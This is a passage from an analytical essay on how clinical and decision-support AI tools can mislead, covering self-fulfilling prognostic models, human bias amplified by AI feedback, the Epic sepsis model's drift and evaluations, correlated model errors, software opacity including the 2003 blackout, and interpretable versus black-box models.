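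van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues (2025), in *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies*, worked out when this happens. They call a model self-fulfilling if its AUC stays the same or rises once people act on it, and harmful if some group then fares worse than before. Their own example concerns radiotherapy for people with terminal cancer. To spare patients the side effects, a medical centre keeps the treatment for those whom a model expects to live longest, which means those with slow-growing tumours. But fast-growing tumours respond better to radiation. The centre now withholds treatment from the people it would have helped, they die sooner, and the gap that the model predicted grows wider.

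The model in this example was correct that patients with fast-growing tumours had died sooner. But the doctors needed to know how much longer each group would live with radiotherapy than without it, and they could not learn this from a forecast of survival under the old policy. Van Amsterdam and colleagues prove that good performance on historical data, even data from other hospitals, does not guarantee that acting on the model will help. In their simulations, the harmful pattern appeared without extreme treatment effects, and the AUC sometimes rose by more than 0.1.

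These are mathematical results and simulations, and they do not show how many hospitals have such a model. The proofs also assume a simple setting, with one yes-or-no characteristic and an earlier policy of treating either everyone or no one. The problem was known in medicine before AI. *Can we learn from hidden mistakes?* (Mertens, King and colleagues, 2021) discusses coma patients whose doctors withdraw life support because they expect a poor outcome. The patient's death then appears to confirm the forecast.

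Even a correct forecast becomes impossible to check in this way. *The self-fulfilling prophecy in medicine* distinguishes prophecies that change the outcome from those that change only how it comes about. Of the 100 flagged patients, 40 died because the doctors withheld treatment, and 60 would have died even with treatment. In the hospital's records, all 100 deaths confirm the forecast, and nothing distinguishes the 40 from the 60.

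The loop can also hide medical progress. *Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* describes a hypothetical model for rationing ECMO, a machine that adds oxygen to the blood outside the body. The model rules out patients whose chance of survival is below 10%, including some who have had stem-cell transplants. If ECMO later improves enough to save these patients, nobody will find out, because they no longer receive it.

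### What monitoring misses and what a trial can find

Hospitals usually monitor a model by tracking its predictive performance, so a rise in AUC from 0.71 to 0.92 would look like success. They could also make the opposite error and mistake a useful model for a failing one. Suppose another model flags 100 people as likely to have a heart attack, and 60 of them would have one without treatment. Doctors give all 100 an effective drug, and only 10 have a heart attack. The share of correct flags has fallen from 60% to 10% because the flags led to effective treatment, but a manager who looked only at accuracy might withdraw the model. Similarly, when an air traffic controller separates two aircraft after a collision warning, the record shows a warning with no collision.

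The AUC therefore means little without knowing what doctors did before and how they use the score. A rising AUC is a sign of harm if doctors used to treat everyone and now treat only patients with good prospects, while a falling AUC is a sign of benefit if they used to treat no one and now treat those at high risk. These rules hold only in the simple setting of the proofs.

Monitoring *calibration* offers limited protection. A model is calibrated if its predicted risks match the observed rates, so that 60% of patients given a 60% risk have the outcome. In the example of the 100 flagged patients, a calibration check would raise an alarm, because the death rate is now 100%. But staff could easily mistake this for drift, in which the patients have changed for outside reasons, and retrain the model on the new data. The model would then predict almost certain death for these patients and pass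 the next check.

A model that is calibrated both before and after deployment is useless for deciding treatment. Van Amsterdam and colleagues prove that a model stays calibrated only if it left treatment unchanged, or changed it only for patients to whom the treatment made no difference.

To find the harm, researchers have to compare patients' outcomes with and without the tool. Van Amsterdam and colleagues recommend a cluster-randomised trial, in which randomly chosen doctors or other caregivers get the tool and the rest do not. Caregivers are randomised because the tool acts through their decisions. In the worked example, such a trial would show about 120 deaths per 200 patients with the tool and 80 without it, regardless of any change in the AUC. Comparing deaths before and after the tool was introduced is easier but gives weaker evidence, since other treatments and policies may have changed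 in the meantime.

When a trial is impossible, developers can try to limit how much earlier predictions distort the data. *Artificial intelligence and medical futility* proposes giving less weight to outcomes that those predictions influenced, though this leaves less data to learn from. It also suggests looking for patients whom doctors treated despite a poor forecast. These patients are valuable evidence, but their doctors may have noticed signs of strength that the records omit, so the patients' survival could make the treatment look more effective than it is.

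### People who learn a model's bias

Feedback can also pass through the operator's judgement. *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements* (Glickman and Sharot, 2024) reports experiments on this with 1,401 people in total. In the main experiment, 50 participants saw groups of 12 faces for half a second and judged whether each group was on average more sad or more happy. Exactly half of the groups were more sad, but participants chose "more sad" 53% of the time. The researchers trained an image model on these 5,000 judgements, which then classified 65% of new groups as more sad.

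The model amplified the bias because the labels were noisy. If a coin lands heads 53% of the time and nothing else helps to predict it, the best strategy is to guess heads every time. Glickman and Sharot checked this explanation by training models on other labels. With accurate labels that were biased 3 points towards "sad", the model's bias was also 3 points. With random labels that had the same bias, the model classified every group as sad, because the slight imbalance put every group on the same side of its decision threshold.

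Another 50 people then did the task with the model. They gave their own answer, saw the model's, and could then change theirs. They changed it in 33% of the cases where the model disagreed with them, compared with 11% for a similar group who saw other people's answers. More importantly, the answers they gave before seeing the model's went from 51% "more sad" in the first round to 61% in the last. The group who saw human answers showed no such change. This shift in independent judgement differs from automation bias, which is the tendency to follow a tool's output instead of looking for evidence oneself.

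Both the answers and the belief that they came from an AI contributed to the rise in "more sad" judgements. When the researchers presented the model's answers as a person's, the participants' share of these judgements rose less, from 51% to 55%. When the researchers presented human answers as an AI's, the share rose from 49% to 55%.

In another experiment, 120 participants estimated what share of a cloud of dots was moving to the right. An algorithm that guessed about 25 percentage points too high raised their average bias from 0.6 to 2.7 points. An accurate algorithm reduced their average error from 15.0 to 13.5 points, so people can learn good judgement from a tool as well as bad. Participants thought the accurate algorithm had influenced them more than the biased one, although the measured influence was equal.

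The researchers also ran an experiment with 100 people using Stable Diffusion, a commercial image generator. White men made up 85% of its pictures of financial managers. After seeing the pictures, participants picked a white man as the most likely financial manager 38% of the time, up from 32% before. A control group that saw abstract patterns showed no significant change.

The participants were recruited through an online platform for short, unfamiliar tasks, whereas a radiologist has years of training and may learn from later test results which judgements were wrong. The experiments do not show how long the effect lasts. They also covered only one pass through the loop, from people to the model to new people, without retraining the model on the new group's answers. A hospital would complete the loop if it updated a tool with diagnoses made by doctors who had been using it.

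## Data and decisions that move at different speeds

If a hospital retrains a tool once a year on its own doctors' diagnoses, the feedback loop takes a year to complete, but the tool may produce new scores every few minutes. *Multiscale dynamics* means processes like these, which affect each other but differ in speed or size. Advice can be wrong because one process has fallen behind another, even if each runs as planned.

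### The clocks in one tool

The Epic Sepsis Model is a useful example because researchers have followed it for years. The model, from the electronic health records supplier Epic Systems, scores hospital patients' risk of sepsis from 0 to 100. Most of the dates below come from two evaluations of its second version, *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) and *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* (Dutta, McMurry and colleagues, 2026).

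| Clock | How it moves |
|---|---|
| Measurements | A monitor reads the heart rate continuously, but a blood count has to come back from the laboratory |
| Database | A result counts only once someone has entered it and the record system has passed it on |
| Score | The software calculates a new one every 15 minutes |
| Local training | Mass General Brigham, a Massachusetts hospital group, trained its copy on patients from January to May 2023 and was still testing it in August 2024 |
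| Supplier's versions | Epic released the first in 2018 and the second in 2022, and over 100 organisations still used the first in August 2025 |
| Staff knowledge | It changes when a hospital trains people or they learn from experience |
| Law | Congress narrowed the definition of a medical device in 2016, and the FDA revised its guidance on the change in 2026 |

Staff knowledge can fall behind a model update without anyone noticing. In the University of Michigan's *Study of 24 U.S. hospitals shows onset of COVID-19 led to spike*, the researcher Karandeep Singh explained that a score from the first version of the sepsis model gave the percentage chance of sepsis within six hours, and that Michigan's wards raised an alert at a score of 6. The second version also runs from 0 to 100, but Dutta and colleagues point out that a score of 60 does not mean a 60% risk. To catch 60% of sepsis cases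 with it, Wong and colleagues had to set the threshold at 14 in Michigan and at 37 in a group of Atlanta hospitals. A nurse who had learned that 10 was a high score would misread a 10 from the second version.

Assaad and Williams class both the age of a tool's data and the slow pace of regulation as dynamic complexity. The two are better treated separately because they need different remedies. Showing the time of a blood test helps a doctor judge an old result, but an outdated rule has to be changed. For slower processes such as regulation, they suggest that a safety review should name in advance the events that call for a new assessment. An organisation can do this without waiting for legislation.

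### One screen, several moments

Suppose a ward screen shows a sepsis score at 2 p.m. The score combines a heart rate from 1:50 p.m., a blood pressure from noon, a blood count from 6 a.m. and a weight from two days ago. Each is the latest value in the database, so the software is working as specified. But a nurse gave the patient fluids at 1 p.m., which affected the heart rate reading, while the blood pressure was measured before the fluids were given. The score therefore describes a combination of values that the patient may never have had at the same time.

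Merging data can also make one thing look like two. If a satellite photographs ten lorries at a bridge at noon and a drone films ten at a depot 15 kilometres away at 12:20, a map without times shows twenty lorries, though they may be the same ten. Designers could correct for a known delay, but Assaad and Williams note that the delay is sometimes unknown, particularly when people have to process intelligence and pass it on.

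A designer can show the age of each input beside the score, or withhold the score when an important input is too old. A single "last updated" time is less helpful because it usually gives the time of the calculation. The ward screen would show 2 p.m. even though the blood count was eight hours old.

### How a list goes out of date

Data can also become wrong while stored unchanged in a database. Suppose a government keeps a list of 1,000 sites, such as barracks, warehouses and schools, and 2% of the correct records become wrong each year because buildings change use. If changes occur at a steady rate, the share of wrong records after t years is 1 − e^(−0.02t). After ten years, about 18% of the records, or 180, are wrong. This is slightly less than ten times 2% because a record that is already wrong cannot become wrong again.

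Regular checks greatly reduce the number of wrong records. If staff check a tenth of the list each year, so that every record is checked once a decade, about 94 records are wrong at any given time. If they check the whole list every year, about 10 are wrong. Both figures assume that each check finds and corrects any error.

The 2% figure is invented, and real changes often come in clusters, for example when an army closes many bases after a war. The share of wrong recommendations may also be higher than the share of wrong records. A tool that looks for unusual activity at barracks could be especially likely to pick out a former barracks that is now a school. That record would look the same on screen as a correct one unless the tool displayed the date it was last checked.

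### How long a reviewer has

A reviewer can catch an outdated record by comparing it with another source, but this takes time. Suppose a tool issues 1,000 recommendations a day to 20 reviewers who each work eight hours. Each reviewer gets 50 recommendations and has at most 9.6 minutes for each, or 7.2 minutes if breaks, handovers and paperwork take two hours of the day. If half of the recommendations arrive during the same two hours and need an immediate answer, reviewers have 4.8 minutes for each of those.

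An organisation can instead start from the time a proper check takes. At 30 minutes per check, 20 reviewers can handle 320 recommendations a day, and checking all 1,000 would take 63 reviewers. Software can double its output overnight, but hiring and training more reviewers takes months.

Liu and Xu (2025), in *Human-controllable AI*, cite a definition of meaningful human control as the capacity to make informed choices "within adequate timeframes". The definition does not specify how many minutes are adequate, and no single number would suit every task. Extra time does not help without independent information. If all 1,000 recommendations relied on records from the ten-year-old list, each reviewer would see about nine wrong ones a day and could not detect them by rereading the same database.

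### The sepsis model before and during the pandemic

*Drift* is a growing mismatch between the data used to build a model and the data it now receives. The first version of the Epic sepsis model performed poorly even before the COVID-19 pandemic. *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (2021) covers 38,455 hospital stays at the University of Michigan between December 2018 and October 2019, of which 2,552 involved sepsis. The model's AUC was 0.63, where 0.5 is no better than guessing. It raised alerts in 6,971 stays, about one in eight of which involved sepsis, and missed 1,709 of the sepsis cases (67%).

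Epic had reported much better results. In the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, one of the Michigan researchers said Epic's analysis wasn't wrong but defined sepsis by billing codes, which the researchers considered imprecise. Wong and colleagues suggest the results may also differ because the tool's first version used antibiotics as an input. A doctor who orders antibiotics usually suspects an infection already, so a score that rises afterwards comes too late to be a useful warning. These are faults in the original design, and a study of less than a year could not show whether the fit was getting worse.

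The pandemic brought a sudden change. Wong, Cao and colleagues (2021), in *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals*, counted the model's alerts in four health systems from November 2019 to April 2020. They used an alert threshold of 6, counted at most one alert per patient per day, and aligned the weeks to each health system's first COVID-19 case.

| Week | Patients in hospital | Alerts per day | Patients with an alert |
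|---|---|---|---|
| Three weeks before the first case | 10,159 | 953 | 9% |
| Week of the first case | 9,830 | 921 | 9% |
| Two weeks after | 6,861 | 1,042 | 15% |
| Three weeks after | 6,634 | 1,363 | 21% |
| Five weeks after | 6,536 | 1,504 | 23% |

Between the first and fourth rows, the number of patients fell by 35% and daily alerts rose by 43%. Nurses in Michigan reported getting too many alerts, and the hospital paused them in April 2020.

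Part of the increase arose because hospitals had cancelled planned operations, so the remaining patients were sicker on average. If none of the absent patients would have set off an alert, the original 953 daily alerts among the remaining 6,634 patients would give a rate of 14%. The other 410 alerts a day must reflect sicker patients, a change in the meaning of the model's inputs, or both. The study did not measure whether the alerts were correct, so the count alone is not enough to separate these causes.

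Finlayson, Subbaswamy and colleagues (2021) go further in *The Clinician and Dataset Shift in Artificial Intelligence*, calling the Michigan alerts spurious and writing that the pandemic "fundamentally altered the relationship between fevers and bacterial sepsis". Their claim is plausible, since one of them chaired the committee that switched the model off and a virus can cause a fever without any bacteria. But their letter gives no figures for the model's accuracy during those weeks.

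They also list less dramatic causes, which work at different speeds. A routine update to a record system can change the definition of an input overnight. Influenza comes and goes with the seasons. The spread of statins, which lower cholesterol, gradually made older models' estimates of heart disease risk less accurate. Doctors recorded sepsis more often when hospitals received higher payments for treating it. A monthly check might catch the software update within weeks but miss a slow trend unless someone compares the results over years.

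### What evaluations of the second version show

The second version of Epic's sepsis model is a different kind of model that combines many small decision trees, and hospitals can train it on their own past patients. Wong and colleagues tested it on 227,091 hospital visits in four health systems that had each adapted it locally. Its AUC ranged from 0.82 to 0.92, compared with 0.65 to 0.84 for the first version. At thresholds that caught 60% of sepsis cases, 13% to 26% of the patients it flagged had sepsis.

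Those figures exclude patients who developed sepsis within the first hour and before a blood count was available, because Epic advises hospitals to ignore the new model's scores until then. In Michigan, this removed 30% of the sepsis cases. Counting them as missed would lower the detection rate there from 60% to 42%. The results may also slightly overstate the model's performance, since a case counted as sepsis only if doctors had ordered cultures and antibiotics, and an alert can prompt those orders. However, sepsis rates stayed close to their earlier levels after the hospitals introduced the new version.

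Dutta and colleagues tested for drift directly. Their hospitals ran the locally trained model from March to August 2024 without showing its scores to clinicians, and calculated its accuracy for each week. They found no decline, although even the newest training data were more than nine months old when the test began. This is good evidence about how the model ages over a few months in ordinary conditions, but the test period included no disruption like the pandemic.

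The choice of sepsis definition also had a large effect. Among the same 198,494 visits, three standard definitions gave between 2,366 and 5,832 cases, and the AUC ranged from 0.85 to 0.94. A hospital that changed its definition could therefore mistake the resulting change in its statistics for drift, although neither the patients nor the model had changed.

Most evaluations use only each patient's highest score, but clinicians receive alerts one at a time. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* (Tuttle, Maas and colleagues, 2026) compared this method with evaluating each hourly prediction of whether sepsis would follow within eight hours. Across 31,951 hospital stays, the AUC was 0.86 per patient but only 0.62 per hourly prediction. The hourly evaluation found about 24 false alerts for every true one.

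Hospitals often mute repeated alerts to spare their staff. When Tuttle and colleagues simulated muting for eight hours after each alert, the AUC fell to 0.53, because an early false alarm could silence a later warning that mattered. They used the model without local training, so a locally adapted version might do better. Wong and colleagues nevertheless recommend muting because it greatly reduced the number of alerts in their simulation. A hospital that mutes alerts should at least count the cases it then misses.

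The second version is clearly an improvement, but none of these evaluations shows whether it saves lives. It also does not help organisations that still use the first version. More frequent retraining would keep a model better matched to current patients, but each update may need new testing and approval.

### Many sites, one model

In spring 2020, sepsis alerts rose in four health systems within weeks of their first COVID-19 cases, although the pattern varied more among smaller hospitals. Hospitals that share a model tend to err in the same direction at the same time. Doctors may also have misjudged the new disease, but some would probably have suspected sepsis too often and others too rarely, and across many hospitals those errors partly cancel out.

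Correlation measures how closely errors move together, from 0 when they are unrelated to 1 when they always rise and fall together. If n sources have errors of the same typical size and every pair has correlation r, averaging their answers multiplies the typical error by the square root of (1 + (n − 1)r)/n.

| Correlation | Error left after averaging 3 sources | Error left after averaging 20 sources |
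|---|---|---|
| 0 | 58% | 22% |
| 0.2 | 68% | 49% |
| 0.77 | 92% | 88% |
| 1 | 100% | 100% |

The third row uses a measured value from *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (Spiro, 2026), which asked models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google for the probability of 568 events whose outcomes were already known. The average correlation between their errors was 0.77, while Spiro gives a typical range of 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters. All three models also overestimated the chance that an event would happen, by an average of 7 to 14 percentage points, and averaging their forecasts would not remove this shared error.

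The models are now old, and the human range comes from other research on different questions. The measure can also overstate how similar the models are. Two forecasters who answered 50% to every question would have perfectly correlated errors, because each error would depend only on the outcome.

A larger comparison supports this. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) used multiple-choice answers from hundreds of models. On one set of questions, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had chosen at random. More accurate models made more similar errors, even when they came from different companies. A hospital that switches to another leading supplier may therefore get more of the same errors than it expects.

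But random choice is a weak baseline, since a tricky question may have one wrong answer that almost everyone picks. *The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (2026) shows that conclusions about excessive agreement can change drastically with the baseline. For a decision-support tool, a good baseline would be how often qualified people make the same mistake on the same cases.

Shared errors matter most to people who would otherwise get a second chance. Kim and colleagues simulated employers who each interviewed the top quarter of applicants for the same job. If 20 employers ranked applicants at random, only about 0.3% would get no interview. When each employer used a randomly chosen language model, about 20% got none. Some of those applicants may have been unsuitable, so their exclusion was not necessarily an error. If all 20 employers used one model and got identical rankings, the same 75% of applicants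 would be rejected by every employer.

Each organisation may still have good reason to choose the shared model. *Monoculture Robust Learning* (2026) summarises a 2021 result by Kleinberg and Raghavan showing that a common scoring rule can look best to each decision-maker but leave everyone worse off overall than varied, independent judgements would.

Human judgements can also become more alike, though the evidence is mixed. Spiro did not detect any influence of language models on the forecasts of a skilled online community, but the test had only a 23% chance of detecting an effect of the size it estimated. In *Tool and Trainer?* (He, Li and colleagues, 2025), 576 medical novices learned to diagnose lung cancer from scans in two experiments. AI help during training led to more shared errors than AI help during the diagnostic task. In the second experiment, however, novices who had AI help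 with earlier cases made fewer shared errors when they later worked alone.

One way to preserve independence is to have a person and an AI judge each case separately, with a second person deciding when the two disagree. Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond AI advice*, simulated this method using more than 41,000 human judgements on tasks such as diagnosing skin cancer and spotting fake videos. The method was right about 4.5 percentage points more often than people who received the AI's advice, but it needed the second person in 22% to 49% of cases, depending on the task.

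The method's advantage depends on the AI being right most of the time. Compared with giving people advice, it did 10.4 points better when the AI was correct and 11.9 points worse when the AI was wrong. The AI was correct in 77% of cases, but if the gains and losses stayed the same, the advantage would disappear once accuracy fell to about 53%. Severe drift in a shared model could cause such a fall at many sites at once.

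## Software that cannot be fully inspected

Hospital staff cannot read a shared model's software and work out when it will go wrong, so they find out only when its accuracy falls. They face three barriers. Most programs have too many possible states for anyone to test them all, suppliers disclose little about the components they sell, and the individual numbers inside a learned model have no readable meaning. The first two barriers existed long before AI, but learned models make them worse.

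### More states than anyone can test

A program's *state* is one complete combination of its settings and stored values. Twenty independent on/off settings give 2²⁰, or 1,048,576, states, and each extra setting doubles the number. The table assumes a computer that runs a thousand tests a second.

| On/off settings | Possible states | Time to test them all |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1,024 | 1 second |
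| 20 | 1,048,576 | 17 minutes |
| 30 | 1.07 billion | 12 days |
| 40 | 1.1 trillion | 35 years |
| 50 | 1.13 quadrillion | 36,000 years |

A stored number usually takes up 32 or 64 bits, each of which can be on or off. The order of events also matters, and ten events can happen in more than 3.6 million orders.

Testers do not need to try every state, because some cannot occur and many others lead to the same behaviour. If the code treats all temperatures between 20 and 30 degrees alike, a tester who has read it can try a few of them and trust the rest. A mathematical proof can cover every state without running the program.

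Testers cannot tell by inspecting a learned model which inputs it will treat alike, and they have far more inputs to consider than with conventional software. The number of possible greyscale images just 100 pixels square, with 256 shades, has over 24,000 digits. In *A Framework for the Assurance of AI-Enabled Systems*, written for the US Department of Defense, Kapusta, Jin and colleagues (2025) add that typically no formal theory guarantees how a learned model will behave. Engineers can test only very small conventional programs exhaustively, although Kapusta, Jin and colleagues imply that this is possible for conventional software in general.

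### Numbers without a meaning of their own

A small neural network might have 20 inputs, two layers of 100 units each, and one output. Each unit multiplies the values it receives by adjustable weights, adds the products and passes on a result. This network has 12,301 adjustable numbers, and an engineer can print all of them.

A reader learns very little from the printout. Suppose the weight between the 14th unit of the first layer and the 62nd unit of the second is 0.37. Its effect depends on the 20 weights that feed the 14th unit and on what the network does with the output of the 62nd. If a programmer swaps two units in a layer along with their connections, the weights change places in the printout but every prediction stays the same. By contrast, the hand-written hydrogen alarm described earlier has two numbers, half the flammability limit and ten seconds, and anyone can see what each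 one does.

### What suppliers leave out

The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin uses "black box" both for a function too complicated for people to understand and for one that its owner keeps secret. Her paper *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2018) discusses COMPAS, a commercial tool that American courts use to estimate whether someone will be arrested again. COMPAS needs more than 130 factors, but the seriousness of the current crime is not one of them. Judges are supposed to account for that themselves, and Rudin thinks many may not know this. Long forms are also more likely to contain mistakes. If 1% of entries have a typing error, about 73% of forms with 130 entries have at least one.

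Governments, like courts, have trouble inspecting software. *Closing the Software Understanding Gap* (2025), by the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and three other agencies, reports that suppliers often describe components vaguely or leave them out, so evaluators skip critical items. Legal and policy obstacles also stop buyers from examining the software they depend on, so they rely instead on suppliers' assurances, monitoring, and lists of components called software bills of materials. The agencies consider these useful but insufficient for national security and critical infrastructure.

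A useful list for a learned model would have to cover the training data and labels as well as the code, because the data and labels also shape the model's behaviour. Bargaining power can overcome secrecy, but not the other two barriers. The agencies note that Russia has demanded software details from companies in exchange for access to its market.

### The blackout of August 2003

A fault in software with no learned model contributed to the largest power failure in North American history. On 14 August 2003, about 50 million people in the United States and Ontario lost electricity, some of them for four days. The U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force's *Final Report on the August 14, 2003 Blackout* (2004) traces the start to FirstEnergy, an Ohio power company. The company's control room relied on software to sound an alarm when a line disconnected or exceeded its limits.

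| Time | What happened | What the operators knew |
|---|---|---|
| 14:14 | The alarms stopped working | Nothing on their screens showed this |
| 14:32 | A neighbouring company phoned about a line that had briefly disconnected | They had no alarm for it and dismissed the report |
| 14:41–14:54 | The main server failed, then its backup | The computer staff received automatic pages but did not tell them |
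| 15:05 | A major line touched a tree and disconnected | They received no alarm |
| 15:08 | The computer staff restarted the main server and thought they had solved the problem | The alarms were still frozen, and nobody asked them to check |
| 15:32–15:41 | Two more major lines hit trees | Callers' reports conflicted with their own picture of the grid |
| 15:42 | An operator told the computer staff about the alarms | They now knew of the failure |
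| Just after 16:00 | The blackout began to spread | |

The backup server did not help because the alarm program was still stalled when it moved there. With both servers down, screens that normally refreshed every few seconds took up to 59 seconds to update, and some paper charts drew flat lines that repeated the last valid reading. The system was still collecting mostly accurate data and sending them to neighbouring organisations. The operators could have searched their screens for changes by hand if they had known they needed to, but they assumed that no alarms meant no trouble and used outdated information to discount correct warnings they received by telephone.

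The Register's *Tracking the Blackout bug* (2004) describes the fault as a race condition, an error that appears only when events coincide in a particular way. Two processes gained permission to change the same data at the same time, which corrupted the data and sent the alarm program into an endless loop. The window for this lasted milliseconds. Engineers at the manufacturer, GE Energy, took about eight weeks to find the fault in roughly a million lines of code. They had to add delays to slow the program down before they could reproduce it.

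GE's Mike Unum pointed out that customers had run the system for over three million hours without triggering the fault, and doubted that more testing would have found it. That averages less than three and a half years for each of 100 utilities. The computer scientist Peter Neumann replied that makers of critical systems were ignoring a large body of research on robust design. Both can be right, because ordinary tests were unlikely to hit a gap of milliseconds, but developers can also check the code for places where two processes might change the same data.

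Besides the software fault, the task force blamed FirstEnergy's poor understanding of its own grid, its overgrown trees, and weak support from the organisations that oversee the grid. The three lines that hit trees were below their emergency limits, carrying 44%, 88% and 93% of them. *August 14, 2003, Blackout* (2004), from the North American Electric Reliability Council, goes further and rejects "the alarm processor failed" as a cause, placing responsibility on people and organisations. CISA's later description of a grid failure "due to software flaws" is therefore too simple.

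FirstEnergy could have managed the risk without finding the fault in advance if its alarm system had been able to warn of its own failure. An air traffic controller in Zurich had the same problem a year earlier, when nothing on the screen showed that the conflict warning was off.

### The software understanding gap

CISA and its partner agencies define "software understanding" as the practice of building and assessing software so that people can verify its functionality, safety and security in normal, abnormal and hostile conditions. The *software understanding gap* arises because manufacturers build software faster than they learn to understand it. The agencies blame decades of investment in producing software rather than in ways of analysing it, and they include AI systems in their warning. In one of their examples, twelve F-22 fighters flying from Hawaii to Japan in 2007 lost navigation,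 fuel and communication systems when an onboard computer crashed as they crossed the International Date Line.

NASA's *Closing the Software Understanding Gap* (2026) applies the warning to the space agency's own missions. The agencies write that the gap is growing ever faster, but they cite incidents and cost estimates rather than measuring the gap. They also use the report to appeal for policy changes and funding.

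The agencies hope that mathematical proof and AI-based analysis can narrow the gap. Bloomfield (2026), in *Understanding*, agrees that proved software would greatly increase confidence, but points out that someone must still judge whether the models behind the proof fit the real world. For example, the computer in the English chemical reactor described earlier followed its specification, so a proof of that would have succeeded, but the reactor would still have overheated. Bloomfield also warns of the "illusion of explanatory depth", in which people believe they understand a complex system until someone asks them to explain it step by step.

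### Intelligence, opacity and the limits of surprise

Opacity depends on a system's size and form. Assaad and Williams write that the more intelligent a system is, the less is known about how it produces its outputs. This is a fair description of a trend, because many of the most capable models are very large neural networks, but it is not a general rule. FirstEnergy's alarm program was not intelligent in any usual sense, yet its makers needed eight weeks to explain one failure. A neural network filled with random numbers is as hard to read as a trained one, although it can do nothing useful. Two systems that perform equally well can also differ greatly in size and form. Rudin reports that three simple rules using only age and past crimes predict new arrests as accurately as COMPAS does with its 130 factors.

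Assaad and Williams also claim that a tool's surprising behaviour stays within its purpose and capabilities. It stays within the tool's capabilities by definition, but this reassures an operator only if somebody knows what those capabilities are. The claim about purpose is doubtful, because a purpose is what designers and users intend, and nothing in the software has to enforce it.

The output format of a narrow tool limits what the tool can do, even when its software cannot be fully inspected. A sepsis model that can only produce a number from 0 to 100 cannot prescribe a drug, however strange the input. The number may still be badly wrong, and a manager may use it for something the designers never intended, such as deciding who gets a bed.

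General-purpose models lack even this protection. Assaad and Williams themselves describe foundation models as designed for a wide range of tasks, so the bounds of purpose are very wide. If a hospital uses such a model to summarise notes, the summary may include an invented test result or an unrequested treatment recommendation. Both are well within the model's capabilities but outside the hospital's purpose. The claim draws on a 2022 paper by Assaad, published before general-purpose chatbots came into wide use.

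Designers can restore some limits by making the model choose from a fixed list, rejecting output in the wrong format, and blocking its access to systems that place orders or send messages. These limits come from the software around the model rather than from its purpose. They restrict the kinds of mistakes that can reach an operator, but the model can still pick the wrong item from the list.

### Readable models and the price of accuracy

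Rudin's answer to opacity is to avoid it. For high-stakes decisions, developers should use *interpretable* models, which have a simple enough form for people to follow. One common type adds up a separate curve for each input:

risk score = starting value + f₁(age) + f₂(temperature) + f₃(blood pressure) + …

A doctor can look at the temperature curve and see how much a fever of 39°C adds to the model's output. If the curve falls where it should rise according to medical knowledge, the developers can investigate. But most readers could not follow two hundred such curves. *Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI)* (2025) notes that this kind of model is readable only while it stays simple, and that tasks with many possible answers remain hard to interpret.

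Rudin argues that readable models need not be less accurate than opaque ones, at least for data in tables with meaningful columns. In a project to predict failures in New York City's power grid, different algorithms differed by at most 1% on a fixed dataset. The larger gains came when the researchers could interpret the results, find mistakes in the data and correct them.

Recent studies partly support Rudin. *Pushing the Boundaries of Interpretability* (2025) describes explainable boosting machines, a modern version of the added curves, as competitive with XGBoost and random forests, two opaque methods that combine many decision trees. The comparison comes from the documentation of the toolkit that provides the method, so it is not independent. *XNNTab* (2025) presents an interpretable neural network that matched opaque models on two datasets and was slightly worse than the tree methods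 on another. *Investigating the Duality of Interpretability and Explainability in Machine Learning* (2025) cites an earlier comparison on 16 biopharmaceutical tasks, in which readable models were less accurate than opaque ones, but only by a limited amount.

Opaque models have since improved. *Thinking in Depth* (2026) ranks methods on 51 datasets with Elo ratings, the system used to rank chess players. The leader, a neural network called TabFM, scored 1,883, while the best tree-based method shown, LightGBM, scored 1,483. According to *TabPFN-3* (2026), a 400-point gap means that the higher-rated model should win about 91% of comparisons. Both models are opaque, so the gap does not measure how much performance is lost by choosing a readable model. But a readable model that only matches tree-based methods may no longer match the best available. Elo ratings also do not reflect the size of each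 win, which could be too small to matter to a patient.

*Interpretable Tabular Foundation Models via In-Context Kernel Regression* (2026) describes a way to make an opaque neural network partly inspectable. Each prediction becomes a weighted average of the answers in past cases, and the weights can be inspected. Accuracy across 55 datasets was 82.88%, within 0.2% of the original network's, or at most about 20 extra errors in 10,000 cases. A doctor could see which earlier patients counted most towards a prediction, but not why the network treated them as similar.

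Rudin has proposed that nobody should deploy a black box for decisions that deeply affect lives without proving that no interpretable model has similar accuracy (summarised in *Interpretable Machine Learning*, 2021). Taken literally, this rule is almost impossible to satisfy, because someone might always find a better interpretable model later. A more workable rule would require developers to try several interpretable models on their own data and publish how their accuracy compares with the black box's.

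Trying only one interpretable method would not be enough. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (Billa, Orlandi and colleagues, 2026) compared 16 of them on 216 datasets. Explainable boosting machines and methods that search for a formula did best at predicting quantities. No method was consistently best at sorting cases into two groups, which is what most alerts do, and the characteristics of a dataset did not reliably predict which method would do best. Methods that aim for very compact models took much longer to train.

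All this evidence concerns tabular data. Rudin accepts that deep learning has large advantages for images, though some readable structure can be built into image models too. A hospital could replace a risk score based on ten laboratory values with a readable model and lose little accuracy, but the evidence does not justify replacing a tool that reads scans.

### What explanations leave out

Developers who keep an opaque model often add an *after-the-fact explanation*, such as a simpler model that imitates the original or a display of the inputs that most influenced a score. Rudin objects that a perfect imitation would make the original unnecessary, so any explanation worth adding must sometimes be wrong. If the imitation agrees with the original in 90% of cases, then in the other 10% it explains an answer the original did not give.

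Even full agreement between two models' outputs would not show that they work the same way. Journalists at ProPublica fitted a simple model to COMPAS scores, found that race mattered in it, and concluded that COMPAS depended on race. Rudin replies that COMPAS may not depend on race beyond race's correlations with age and criminal history. A tool that does not use race as an input can still disadvantage a racial group, but it would need a different correction from a tool that does.

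A common explanation for an image model's answer is a *saliency map*, which highlights the areas of the image that most affected the answer. In Rudin's example, a picture of a dog, the map of the evidence for "Siberian husky" looks almost the same as the map for "transverse flute". The maps show which parts of the picture the model used but not how it used them.

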